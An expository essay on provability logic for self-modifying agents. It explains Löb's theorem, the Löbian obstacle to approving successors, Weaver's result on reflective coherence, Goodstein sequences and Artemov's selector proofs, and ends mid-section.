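# Uniform versus pointwise self-trust in agents that reason about their own soundness

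## Background: agents that act only on what they can prove

In the logic of rational agency, self-trust is an agent's acceptance that its own reasoning leads to true conclusions. An agent has pointwise self-trust if it accepts its reasoning one instance at a time, checking the steps of each proof it is given and believing the result. It has uniform self-trust if it accepts the general statement that whatever it can prove is true. In formal theories, this general statement is considerably stronger than its instances, and an agent may be able to endorse every proof it will ever see without having a proof that its proofs are reliable.

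Logicians have studied what a theory can prove about its own proofs since Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931, and Martin Löb proved a sharper result in 1955. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied these results to agents that modify themselves, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They asked when an agent can approve a successor, either another agent it builds or a later version of itself.

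### The proof criterion and the parent's problem

Suppose an agent has a goal G, a set of possible actions and a formal theory T, consisting of axioms and the ordinary rules of logic. Before taking an action a, the agent looks for a proof in T of the sentence "if the agent takes a, then G comes about". If it finds one, it may take a; otherwise it does not. We also assume that the agent's environment is a computer program, so that statements about what happens can be translated into arithmetic. If every theorem of T is true, every action the agent takes achieves G.

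One of the available actions may be to build another agent that works by the same rule. The parent must still prove that if it builds the successor, G comes about. If the successor is very simple, the parent could check everything the successor might do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain why this method does not work for a successor smarter than its parent. A parent that could work out its successor's choice in every situation would already have all of the successor's answers, so the successor would in no sense be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for humans to predict the behaviour of anything more intelligent than they are.

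Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares coined the term Vingean reflection for reliable reasoning about successors more intelligent than the reasoner. In their abstract, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page *New report* (2015), they conclude that such reasoning has to be in abstract terms. They illustrate the point with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, since that would have required them to play world-class chess themselves, but they knew from the code that it was trying to win.

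The parent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor never acts without a proof in T, but it cannot foresee which action the successor will choose or which proof will support that choice. So the parent needs a general statement that whenever the successor has a proof that b works, b does work. If the successor submitted every proof for approval, the parent could check and approve each one, but this would require permanent supervision, and the parent has to decide before the first proof arrives.

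Nobody in this literature expects real agents to rely on proofs alone. MIRI calls that unlikely but defends formal proof as the best model of abstract reasoning available at the time. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, concede that logic is a poor tool for describing a physical environment, though a natural one for reasoning about the source code of an agent's future version. In recent work on programming languages, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a similar idea, that any change a system makes to itself should have to carry a proof.

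### Arithmetic about proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and the successor operation S, which adds one. Its axioms are the elementary rules for these symbols and the induction scheme: for each formula A, if A holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then A holds of every number. The numeral for n is the term S…S0 with n occurrences of S. A sentence can use a numeral to refer to a particular number, such as 7, while a sentence that begins "for all x" is about everything the variable x ranges over.

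A formula is a finite string of symbols and a proof is a finite list of formulas, so a fixed scheme can assign a code number to each. Whether the number p codes a correct proof of φ is then a question that a mechanical calculation settles. Write Prf(p, φ) for the arithmetical formula that expresses it. The provability predicate, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, puts an existential quantifier in front:

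□φ = "there is a number p such that Prf(p, φ)".

If φ has a free variable x, □φ(x) means that there is a proof of the sentence obtained by substituting the numeral for x into φ. Let ⊥ be a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. The consistency sentence Con(PA) is ¬□⊥, or written out, "for every p, p does not code a proof of ⊥". The same definitions work for any theory T that contains enough arithmetic and has a mechanically recognisable list of axioms. A subscript on the box shows which theory is meant.

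A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, since contradictions are false, but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods.

A model of PA is any structure in which the axioms hold. The standard model consists only of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Nonstandard models contain these numbers and also elements larger than all of them. To show that nonstandard models exist, we add to PA a new constant c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2, and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the new axioms, and any finite number of them hold in the standard model if c names a large enough number. So the enlarged theory is consistent, and by Gödel's completeness theorem every consistent theory has a model. In this model, c names an element that no numeral names.

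The completeness theorem also implies that PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in all its models. So any truth about the ordinary numbers that PA doesn't prove is false in some nonstandard model.

The number and order of the quantifiers at the front of a sentence largely determine how it behaves under proof. In the following table, A is a formula whose own quantifiers all have explicit upper bounds, so a finite calculation decides whether A holds in each case.

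| Form | Shape | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is an x with A(x) | "This program eventually halts." |
| Π1 | for all x, A(x) | "This program never halts." |
| Π2 | for all x there is a y with A(x, y) | "This program halts on every input." |

Each sentence □φ is Σ1, because it asserts that a search for a proof would succeed. Con(PA) is Π1.

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If ∃x A(x) is such a sentence, some number n satisfies A, and the calculation that checks A(n) can be written out as a proof in PA. PA also proves each instance of this fact, namely σ → □σ for each Σ1 sentence σ. Neither result holds for Π1 sentences in general. PA can refute a false one by verifying a counterexample, but a true one may have no proof, because no finite calculation checks every case.

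### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

The arguments below rely mainly on three facts about the box. Löb isolated them in 1955, simplifying conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939. The notation PA ⊢ A means "PA proves A".

- (D1) If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- (D2) PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (D3) PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

D1 holds because an actual proof of A has a definite code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. D2 reflects the fact that joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as a last line gives a proof of B. D3 is the reasoning behind D1 carried out inside PA. It is a special case of σ → □σ, because □A is Σ1.

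Missing from the list is □A → A, the statement that if A is provable then A is true. This is the soundness scheme, with one sentence for each A. Everyone who trusts PA believes all of its instances. Löb's theorem determines which of them PA proves:

*If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.*

The proof also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma: for any formula C(x), there is a sentence B such that PA proves that B is equivalent to C applied to B's own code number. We choose C so that B is equivalent to "if B is provable, then A". Every line below is a theorem of PA, given the assumption in line 1.

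1. □A → A (the assumption)
2. B ↔ (□B → A) (diagonal lemma)
3. □(B → (□B → A)) (from 2 by D1)
4. □B → □(□B → A) (from 3 by D2)
5. □(□B → A) → (□□B → □A) (D2)
6. □B → (□□B → □A) (from 4 and 5)
7. □B → □□B (D3)
8. □B → □A (from 6 and 7)
9. □B → A (from 8 and 1)
10. B (from 9 and 2)
11. □B (from 10 by D1)
12. A (from 9 and 11)

The proof uses the assumption only at line 9, to remove the box from A. Lines 2 to 8 hold for any A. Each line is an ordinary deduction, even though the argument looks circular. The only unusual ingredient is the sentence B, whose existence the diagonal lemma guarantees.

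Löb's theorem answers a question that Leon Henkin raised in 1952, whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. It is, because one direction of the equivalence is the theorem's assumption. More importantly for self-trust, PA proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it already proves A, so the provability of A can never serve in PA as evidence for an A that is not otherwise established.

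Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by taking A to be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA), so if PA proves Con(PA), it also proves ⊥. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. The same argument covers every theory T of the kind described above. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes, the theorem concerns derivability within a given system. Ordinary set theory proves Con(PA), but it does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

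### Consistent theories that go wrong

PA can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself. Suppose PA is consistent, so that no number codes a proof of ⊥. Calculation verifies this for each particular n, so PA proves "0 does not code a proof of ⊥", "1 does not code a proof of ⊥" and so on through all the numerals. But PA does not prove the general statement "no number codes a proof of ⊥", which is Con(PA). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same formula to show that "for every x, □A(x)" does not imply "□ for every x, A(x)". The converse implication is a theorem of PA, because a proof of a general claim can be specialised to each number.

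PA leaves the general statement undecided, but another theory may prove its negation. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula φ, it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and also proves that some number does not satisfy φ. Gödel introduced the notion in proving his first incompleteness theorem. The standard example is PA + ¬Con(PA), which adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is. If it proved a contradiction, PA alone would prove that ¬Con(PA) leads to a contradiction, and so would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent PA. Because the theory contains PA, it proves of each standard number that it does not code a proof of ⊥, and by its extra axiom it also proves that some number does. These results don't contradict each other, because the theory never proves of a specific numeral that it codes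 such a proof. In every model of the theory, the supposed proof of ⊥ is a nonstandard element, larger than every standard number. It satisfies the formula Prf but corresponds to no finite list of formulas.

An agent that used PA + ¬Con(PA) as its theory would make mistakes. Suppose its goal is to make a bell ring, and one of its actions is to switch on a machine that checks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and rings the bell when it reaches a number that codes a PA proof of ⊥. The theory proves that the machine will ring the bell, so switching it on satisfies the proof criterion, but the bell never rings. The agent has made no logical error, and no observation at any finite time refutes its prediction, because the theory puts no bound on how long the search takes. So it isn't enough for a parent to know that its successor's theory is consistent. It has to know that the successor's theorems are true, at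 least those on which the successor acts.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe how a parent would like to reason about a successor that uses the parent's own theory T. Their agents use a slightly laxer criterion than the one above, under which an action is acceptable if T proves that it leads either to G or to nothing of importance. Let b range over the successor's possible actions. Write does(b) for "the successor takes b", and ok(b) for "if the successor takes b, then G comes about or nothing of importance happens". The box means provability in T. In simplified notation, the parent reasons in T as follows.

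1. If the parent builds the successor, then for every b, does(b) → □ok(b). (The successor's code allows no action without a proof.)
2. **For every b, □ok(b) → ok(b). (This line requires the soundness scheme for T.)**
3. If the parent builds the successor, then for every b, does(b) → ok(b). (From 1 and 2.)
4. If the parent builds the successor, then whatever action the successor takes, G comes about or nothing of importance happens. (From 3 and the meaning of ok.)
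5. If the parent builds the successor and it takes no action, nothing of importance happens. (The successor has no other effects.)
6. If the parent builds the successor, then G comes about or nothing of importance happens. (From 4 and 5.)

Line 6 is the statement the parent's criterion requires. The derivation also satisfies the Vingean principle, because b appears only under "for every" and the parent never predicts a particular choice. Everything except line 2 comes from reading the successor's design.

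Löb's theorem blocks line 2. Suppose that T proved line 2. A proof of "for every b, ok(b)" yields a proof of each case, and by line 2 each provable case is true. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if "for every b, ok(b)" is provable, then it is true. This is the assumption of Löb's theorem with "for every b, ok(b)" in the place of A. So T must already prove that every action open to the successor is acceptable, whether or not the successor has a proof of anything. The successor's proof checking then contributes nothing to the parent's approval, and the parent would also approve a successor that chose its actions at random. If the parent instead adopted the soundness scheme for its own theory for every formula, the instance for ⊥ would give a proof of Con(T), and T would be inconsistent.

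Fallenstein and Soares reach the same impasse with expected utilities, so it isn't caused by using a goal that an action either achieves or does not. Their agent has a fallback policy, which specifies a default action for each observation, and an untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose a different action, with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default. A verifier checks the proof, and if the proof fails, the agent takes the default action.

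Now suppose the proposed action is to rewrite the agent as a new agent of the same type, with its own theory T′ and its own fallback policy. Suppose also that T proves that following the new fallback policy after the rewrite would be at least as good as the old default. To approve the rewrite, the parent still has to show that whatever the new agent observes, its choice will be at least as good as its new default. If the new agent takes the default, there is nothing to show. Otherwise, its verifier has accepted a proof in T′ that the other action is at least as good, and the parent has to conclude that the action really is at least as good. For this it needs, for every formula φ, "for all n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)".

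The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory that extends set theory and has this scheme for itself, with T = T′, but such a theory is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. Löb's theorem implies that T could have even a single useful instance of the scheme only if it proved that every possible action is at least as good as the new default, which would make the new fallback policy the worst one available. If T and T′ are both standard set theory, the derivation cannot continue, and the agent cannot justify the rewrite.

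Fallenstein and Soares find the same obstacle in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than not rewriting. Such a machine cannot verify a copy of itself that uses the same theory. If the alternative to a rewrite is to carry on unchanged, the machine also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the unchanged machine might happen to approve the best possible policy through a contradiction.

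The online essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* summarises Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result as the claim that an agent can trust only agents with strictly weaker reasoning systems, where trust means a formal proof that the other agent's conclusions will be true. This goes a little beyond the theorem. Löb's argument shows that a consistent T cannot prove the soundness scheme for T itself, or for any T′ that T can prove to include T. It does not cover theories that T cannot prove to include T, and some constructions of endless chains of successors rely on this exception. The essay's description does fit the simplest way round the obstacle, in which the parent reasons in T with the soundness scheme for T added as axioms. The parent can then complete the derivation for a successor that reasons in T alone, but that successor lacks the added axioms and so cannot use the same argument to approve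 a copy of itself.

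## What "every instance" can mean: proofs, sentences and numbers

Löb's theorem blocks the line "for every b, □ok(b) → ok(b)" in the parent's reasoning. This line generalises over proofs and sentences as well as the action b. It covers every proof the successor might find, because the box contains its own quantifier, "there is a number p that codes a proof". It covers many sentences because ok(b) is a different sentence for each b. An agent can have a general claim about proofs without having one about sentences or numbers, and the three kinds of claim behave differently in arithmetic.

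Proofs are the simplest case. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own formal system. If the assistant hands over a particular proof p of A, the machine can check p line by line and accept A. If the assistant reports only that it has found a proof, the machine learns □A, the statement that some proof of A exists. It cannot infer A from this, even with perfect knowledge of the assistant's program.

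A machine needs the whole soundness scheme to accept such reports about any sentence. Arithmetic cannot state the scheme as one sentence because, as Alfred Tarski proved, no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. This problem does not arise when φ appears only under the box, because the provability predicate applies to the code numbers of sentences. For example, "for every sentence φ, if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable" is a single arithmetical sentence.

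Quantification over numbers is easy to express. If φ(x) is a formula with a free variable, "for every n, φ(n)" and "for every n, □φ(n)" are both ordinary sentences, so the quantifier can go either inside or outside the box.

### Four claims about one formula

Let T be PA or an extension of PA whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. The notation ∀n means "for every number n". Someone who says that T "proves every instance of φ", or that T "proves φ in general", might mean any of the following.

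1. T ⊢ φ(0), T ⊢ φ(1), T ⊢ φ(2) and so on: T proves each instance.
2. T ⊢ ∀n □φ(n): T proves that it proves each instance.
3. T ⊢ ∀n φ(n): T proves the general claim.
4. T ⊢ □∀n φ(n): T proves that it proves the general claim.

The first line states infinitely many separate facts about T, and T may have no single theorem that combines them. Each of the other lines states one theorem.

If T proves ∀n φ(n), everything else follows: T proves each φ(n) by specialisation, □∀n φ(n) by D1, and from that ∀n □φ(n). If T is sound and proves □∀n φ(n), then □∀n φ(n) is true, which means that T proves ∀n φ(n). Similarly, if a sound T proves ∀n □φ(n), then T proves each φ(n).

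Without soundness, these last steps fail. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it is inconsistent, so it proves that it proves every sentence, including "for all n, n ≠ n". But if PA is consistent, so is this theory, and it therefore proves no instance of n ≠ n.

We get from ∀n □φ(n) to the instances by reasoning about T from outside. Artemov (2025) points out in *Non-Compact Proofs* that PA cannot take this step from inside. From the theorem ∀n □φ(n), PA can derive □φ(5), but to derive φ(5) from that it would need □φ(5) → φ(5), an instance of the soundness scheme.

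If T is sound, it proves the general claim exactly when it proves that the claim is provable in T. Either of these implies that T proves the single statement "every instance is provable in T", which implies that T proves each instance. Neither implication can be reversed in general.

### Explicit reflection

Take a particular number p and a particular sentence φ. Explicit reflection is the statement "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ", and T always proves it:

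T ⊢ Prf(p, φ) → φ.

Nogina's *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) gives the short proof. If p codes a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and therefore also the weaker statement "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does not code a proof of φ, a finite calculation shows this, so T proves ¬Prf(p, φ), and therefore the same implication. Kurt Gödel noticed this result in a 1938 lecture. According to Artemov, the lecture was not published until 1995, and by then other logicians had found the result independently.

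This endorsement is weaker than it may seem, because when p codes a proof of φ, T's proof of the implication is just that proof with a line added at the end. The agent relies only on the steps in p and needs no belief about its proofs in general.

T also proves that explicit reflection is provable for every p:

T ⊢ ∀p □(Prf(p, φ) → φ).

To see this, we repeat the argument inside T. Let p be any number. If p codes a proof of φ, then φ is provable, and so is the implication. If p does not code a proof of φ, then a calculation verifies ¬Prf(p, φ). T proves that all statements verified this way are provable, so □¬Prf(p, φ) holds and the implication is again provable. In *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014), Nogina derives this key step about calculation in the form □Prf(p, φ) ∨ □¬Prf(p, φ), which means that every claim about a particular proof is either provable or refutable.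 The argument works for any φ, so T even proves a single sentence that covers every p and every φ.

Now move the quantifier inside the box. The result would be a proof in T of

∀p (Prf(p, φ) → φ).

The variable p does not occur in φ, so this sentence is logically equivalent to "if there is a p that codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T proves φ. An agent that reasons in T can therefore prove that it can vouch for any individual proof it might receive, and still be unable to prove the general statement that covers all of them.

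When the quantifier is outside, each number p can have its own proof, but when it is inside, one proof has to work for every element of every model of T, including nonstandard elements. Grobner (2026) uses this difference in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* to explain why a consistent T proves each instance of Con(T) but not Con(T) itself.

Nogina also considers an agent working in PA that has not verified that p codes a proof of φ, but has a proof that it does. To conclude φ, the agent needs the principle □Prf(p, φ) → φ, which is equivalent to Con(PA). If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including Prf(p, ⊥), so the principle with ⊥ for φ would yield ⊥. The principle therefore implies Con(PA). Conversely, suppose PA is consistent and proves Prf(p, φ). If p did not code a proof of φ, PA would prove that too and would be inconsistent.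 So p does code a proof of φ, and explicit reflection gives φ.

With two boxes, the principle □□Prf(p, φ) → φ is equivalent to "PA does not prove its own inconsistency", which is stronger than Con(PA). Nogina shows that each further box gives a strictly stronger principle, and that the full scheme □φ → φ is stronger than each of them.

### Reflectively coherent quantified belief

Löb's theorem concerns implications that T might prove. We could ask for less, namely a rule: whenever T proves □φ, T also proves φ. Every sound theory obeys this rule, even though it does not prove □φ → φ in general. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked for the corresponding rule with a quantifier, which they called reflectively coherent quantified belief:

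*Whenever T ⊢ ∀n □φ(n), also T ⊢ ∀n φ(n).*

An agent that believes that for every n it can prove φ(n) seems to have all the evidence it needs to conclude that every n satisfies φ. In Weaver's version, the machine may take some action only once it has proved ∀n φ(n). It has proved that for every n it can prove φ(n), but it still may not act because it has not proved ∀n φ(n) itself.

Weaver proved that no consistent theory of the kind we are considering obeys the rule. Let A(n) be the formula "n does not code a proof of ⊥ in T". We reason in T.

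1. Let n be any number. Either n codes a proof of ⊥ in T or it does not.
2. If it does not, a finite calculation verifies this, so T proves A(n).
3. If it does, T is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so T proves A(n).
4. In both cases T proves A(n). Since n was arbitrary, ∀n □A(n).

These steps use only elementary facts about proofs and calculations, so T ⊢ ∀n □A(n). If T obeyed the rule, it would also prove ∀n A(n). But ∀n A(n) is Con(T), and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent T does not prove Con(T). So T does not obey the rule.

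Weaver credits the argument for line 4 to a 1962 paper by Solomon Feferman. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, gives the same argument and makes the second step precise. That step requires T to prove the general statement "for every n, if A(n), then □A(n)", not just each instance separately. T does prove it, because a weak fragment of PA already does.

In the third step, the proof of A(n) comes from a contradiction, and A(n) is false. Line 4 is therefore no evidence about whether T is consistent. Heck's example is PA + 0 = 1, which is plainly inconsistent. The weak fragment proves that, for each n, even this theory proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in it. So an agent's proof that it can prove each instance of its own consistency is no reason to trust the agent.

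We can say exactly how much the theorem ∀n □φ(n) is worth when a finite calculation decides each φ(n). In that case T proves the equivalence

∀n □φ(n) ↔ (Con(T) → ∀n φ(n)).

From left to right, suppose that T proves each φ(n) and is consistent. If some φ(n) were false, the calculation would refute it, and T would prove both φ(n) and its negation. From right to left, suppose that consistency implies ∀n φ(n). If T is consistent, every φ(n) is true and the calculation provides a proof of it. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything. So T proves that it proves each instance exactly when it can derive the general claim from its own consistency. If φ(n) is Weaver's formula A(n), the right-hand side is Con(T) → Con(T), which is trivially provable.

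The equivalence also helps with Heck's example of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Mathematicians have now proved the conjecture, and each instance can be checked by trying the smaller primes, so we know that PA proves each instance. Heck observes that this gives us no reason to believe that PA proves that it proves them all. To do that, PA would have to derive the conjecture from Con(PA), and the conjecture's truth does not guarantee that it can.

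Weaver's machine could be permitted to act on a proof that a sentence is provable whenever it may act on the sentence itself. This would deal with the assistant that reports a proof without showing it. It would not help with reflective coherence, because the new permission requires □∀n φ(n) and the machine has only ∀n □φ(n). The scheme of uniform reflection would supply the inference from ∀n □φ(n) to ∀n φ(n), if the agent accepted the scheme as further axioms. Weaver's own remedy adds a separate predicate for what an agent may rightly assert.

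### Goodstein sequences: PA proves that it proves each instance

Weaver's formula is about proofs, but the gap also appears in a statement about ordinary numbers, one that concerns Goodstein sequences. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written as sums of powers of 2, and so on until no number larger than 2 appears. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. Writing that term in base 3 in the same way, replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and the process continues until the sequence reaches 0.

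The sequence that starts at 3 is short. The last column of the table replaces the base by ω, the first infinite ordinal number.

| Base | Number written in that base | Value | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From base 4 on, the value is smaller than the base, so there is nothing to replace and each step only subtracts 1.

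The sequence that starts at 4 has 2² as its first value. Replacing the 2s with 3s gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. The next values are 41, 60, 83 and 109. The sequence keeps rising for a very long time, then stays level, and finally falls by 1 at each step. In *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (1982), Kirby and Paris give the step at which it first reaches 0 as 3·2^402653211 − 3, a number with more than 121 million digits. In the sequence that starts at 266, the second value is about 10^38 and the third about 10^616.

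Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces each base with ω, which turns the sequence into a sequence of ordinals. If the original sequence starts at 4, the ordinals begin ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, because the old and new bases both become ω. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller, so the ordinals decrease at every step, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. The ordinals are all smaller than ε₀, the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

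Let G(m) be the sentence "the Goodstein sequence that starts at m reaches 0". It is Σ1, because it asserts that a calculation eventually stops. Every G(m) is true by Goodstein's theorem, and PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves each G(m). The table is practically the proof for m = 3, but for m = 4 a proof that ran through the sequence would be far too long to write down.

PA cannot use this reasoning to prove that it proves each G(m), since the reasoning assumes that all the sequences end. It can instead use transfinite induction. The chapter *Transfinite Induction*, in *A Model-Theoretic Approach to Proof Theory*, presents Gerhard Gentzen's classical result that PA proves induction up to any fixed ordinal below ε₀. The proof uses more complicated formulas to get longer inductions. To show that a property A holds of all ordinals below ω^α, given that A holds of an ordinal whenever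 it holds of all smaller ones, we use a second property, A⁺. An ordinal γ has A⁺ if, for every β, whenever A holds of everything below β, it also holds of everything below β + ω^γ. Induction up to α for A⁺ gives induction up to ω^α for A. Repeating this k times takes us from ω to a tower of ωs whose height grows with k, and each repetition adds quantifiers to the formula for which we use ordinary induction.

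For a given m, we can calculate how high a tower its sequence needs and write out the corresponding proof of G(m). The recipe is mechanical, and PA proves by induction on the height of the tower that it always succeeds. Therefore PA ⊢ ∀m □G(m). (A computable procedure for proving each instance, together with a proof in PA that it works, is what Artemov calls a selector proof.)

But Kirby and Paris showed that PA does not prove ∀m G(m). They construct a nonstandard model of PA in which the Goodstein sequence starting from d, a tower of 2s of nonstandard height, never reaches 0. Sequences starting from standard numbers still reach 0 in the model. Since PA proves ∀m □G(m), that sentence holds in the model too, so the model contains a "proof" of G(d). Like the supposed proof of ⊥ in a model of PA + ¬Con(PA), this "proof" is a nonstandard element that corresponds to no real proof.

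According to Artemov, such gaps arise because a proof of ∀m G(m) would use only finitely many axioms of PA, whereas a method for proving the instances may use more and more of them. Kirby and Paris make the need for stronger induction precise. They let the starting base n vary and restrict PA's induction axioms to formulas with k alternating blocks of quantifiers, beginning with "there is". The restricted theory proves termination for all starts below a tower in which n occurs k times with a fixed number on top, but not for all starts below a tower in which n occurs k + 1 times. Running a sequence to its end needs no such induction, but proving in PA that every run ends would mean proving the general claim itself.

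PA's consistency alone does not justify the step from ∀m □G(m) to ∀m G(m), because a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does. The step requires 1-consistency, which means that PA is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. If PA proved a false Σ1 sentence, it would contradict a true Π1 sentence, so if PA is 1-consistent, every G(m) it proves is true. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) describes a larger family of sequences, in which the base may rise by any simple computable rule (a primitive recursive one), and states that PA proves that all these sequences terminate if and only if PA is 1-consistent.

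For the larger family, unprovability follows from results available in 1944. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, explains that termination implies that no primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below ε₀ decreases forever. Gentzen had shown that this implies Con(PA), so if PA proved termination, it would prove its own consistency. Goodstein's first draft claimed unprovability, but he removed the claim after the referee, Paul Bernays, objected that the theorem covered every possible way of raising the base, which PA cannot express.

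Suppose an agent that reasons in PA builds a successor that will receive a number m, run the Goodstein sequence from m and ring a bell when the sequence reaches 0. For any m that the agent learns in advance, it can prove that the bell will ring. It can also prove that such a proof exists for every m. But if it has to approve the successor before m arrives, it needs ∀m G(m), which PA does not prove.

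### Consistency of set theory: PA proves each instance without proving that it does

ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard system of axioms for sets that is much stronger than PA. Let C(n) be the arithmetical formula "n does not code a proof of ⊥ in ZF", and suppose ZF is consistent. Then each C(n) is true, and a finite calculation verifies it, so PA proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on.

PA does not prove ∀n □C(n), where the box means provability in PA. A finite calculation decides each C(n), so by the equivalence above, a proof of ∀n □C(n) would give PA a proof of

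Con(PA) → Con(ZF).

PA proves every instance, but it cannot prove that it does. If it could, ZF would prove this too, since ZF proves everything that PA proves. ZF also proves Con(PA), so it would then prove Con(ZF), which contradicts Gödel's second theorem if ZF is consistent.

Weaver's argument doesn't apply here because its third step fails. If some n did code a proof of ⊥ in ZF, ZF would prove every sentence, including C(n). PA would refute C(n) by a computation that checks the proof, and it could also prove C(n) only if PA itself were inconsistent.

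The result depends on which theory proves the instances. ZF proves "for every n, ZF proves C(n)" by Weaver's argument, and Grobner describes a mechanical procedure that produces the proofs of each C(n). PA also proves this sentence, since Heck's version of the argument needs only a weak fragment of PA and applies to any theory with enough arithmetic. But PA does not prove "for every n, PA proves C(n)". An agent that reasons in PA could check and reject each candidate proof of a contradiction in ZF that it receives, but it could not prove beforehand that it would always be able to do so.

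## Does a checked method for proving each instance amount to self-trust?

PA can prove beforehand that it will always be able to reject a candidate PA proof of a contradiction, and it can specify the procedure. It cannot do this for ZF proofs. Artemov (2019) argued in *The Provability of Consistency* that a theory with such a procedure has proved its own consistency, in the sense David Hilbert gave the word in the 1920s. If he is right, an agent might have a kind of uniform self-trust that Gödel's second theorem does not rule out.

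### Selector proofs

The definition in Artemov (2024), *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, starts from a series of sentences F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. A selector proof of the series in a theory T has two parts:

- a selector, which is a primitive recursive function s that takes each n to the code of a T-proof of Fₙ;
- a verifier, which is an ordinary proof in T of the sentence ∀n Prf(s(n), Fₙ).

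A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. A machine can check whether a given pair is a selector proof because both parts of the pair are finite.

Mathematicians use such proofs without naming them. Artemov's main example is complete induction, the principle that if a formula ψ holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then ψ holds of every number. No single sentence in the language of PA states this for all ψ. The textbook proof takes an arbitrary ψ and applies ordinary induction to the formula "ψ holds of everything below x". This recipe turns each ψ into a PA proof of complete induction for ψ, and PA can prove that the recipe always works.

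If the series consists of the instances φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ... of a single formula, selector provability lies between the general claim and the bare instances. A proof of ∀n φ(n) gives a selector, which adds a line specialising the proof to n. A selector proof in T, in turn, makes each instance provable in T. If m is the value of s(n), then T proves Prf(m, φ(n)), and by explicit reflection it also proves Prf(m, φ(n)) → φ(n), so it proves φ(n). This argument does not assume that T is consistent. Artemov points out that getting the same conclusion from ∀n □φ(n) would require assuming that T is 1-consistent.

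Apart from this, the difference between a selector proof and a proof of ∀n □φ(n) is small. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) allows any selector that the theory proves has a value for every input. If T is sound and proves ∀n □φ(n), then "search for the smallest proof of φ(n)" is such a selector. So a sound theory has a selector proof of φ in this wider sense exactly when it proves ∀n □φ(n). PA therefore has a selector proof that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but none for the instances of ZF's consistency.

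### Two selectors for the consistency scheme

As before, let A(n) be the formula "n does not code a proof of ⊥ in T". The consistency scheme of T is the series A(0), A(1), A(2), …, whereas Con(T) is the single sentence ∀n A(n). Grobner turns the two cases of Weaver's argument against reflective coherence into a selector for the scheme, which works for any T with enough arithmetic and a mechanically recognisable list of axioms. If n does not code a proof of ⊥ in T, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does code one, the selector adds a few lines to that proof to derive A(n) from ⊥. Both are elementary operations on finite strings, and T can prove that the result is always a proof of A(n).

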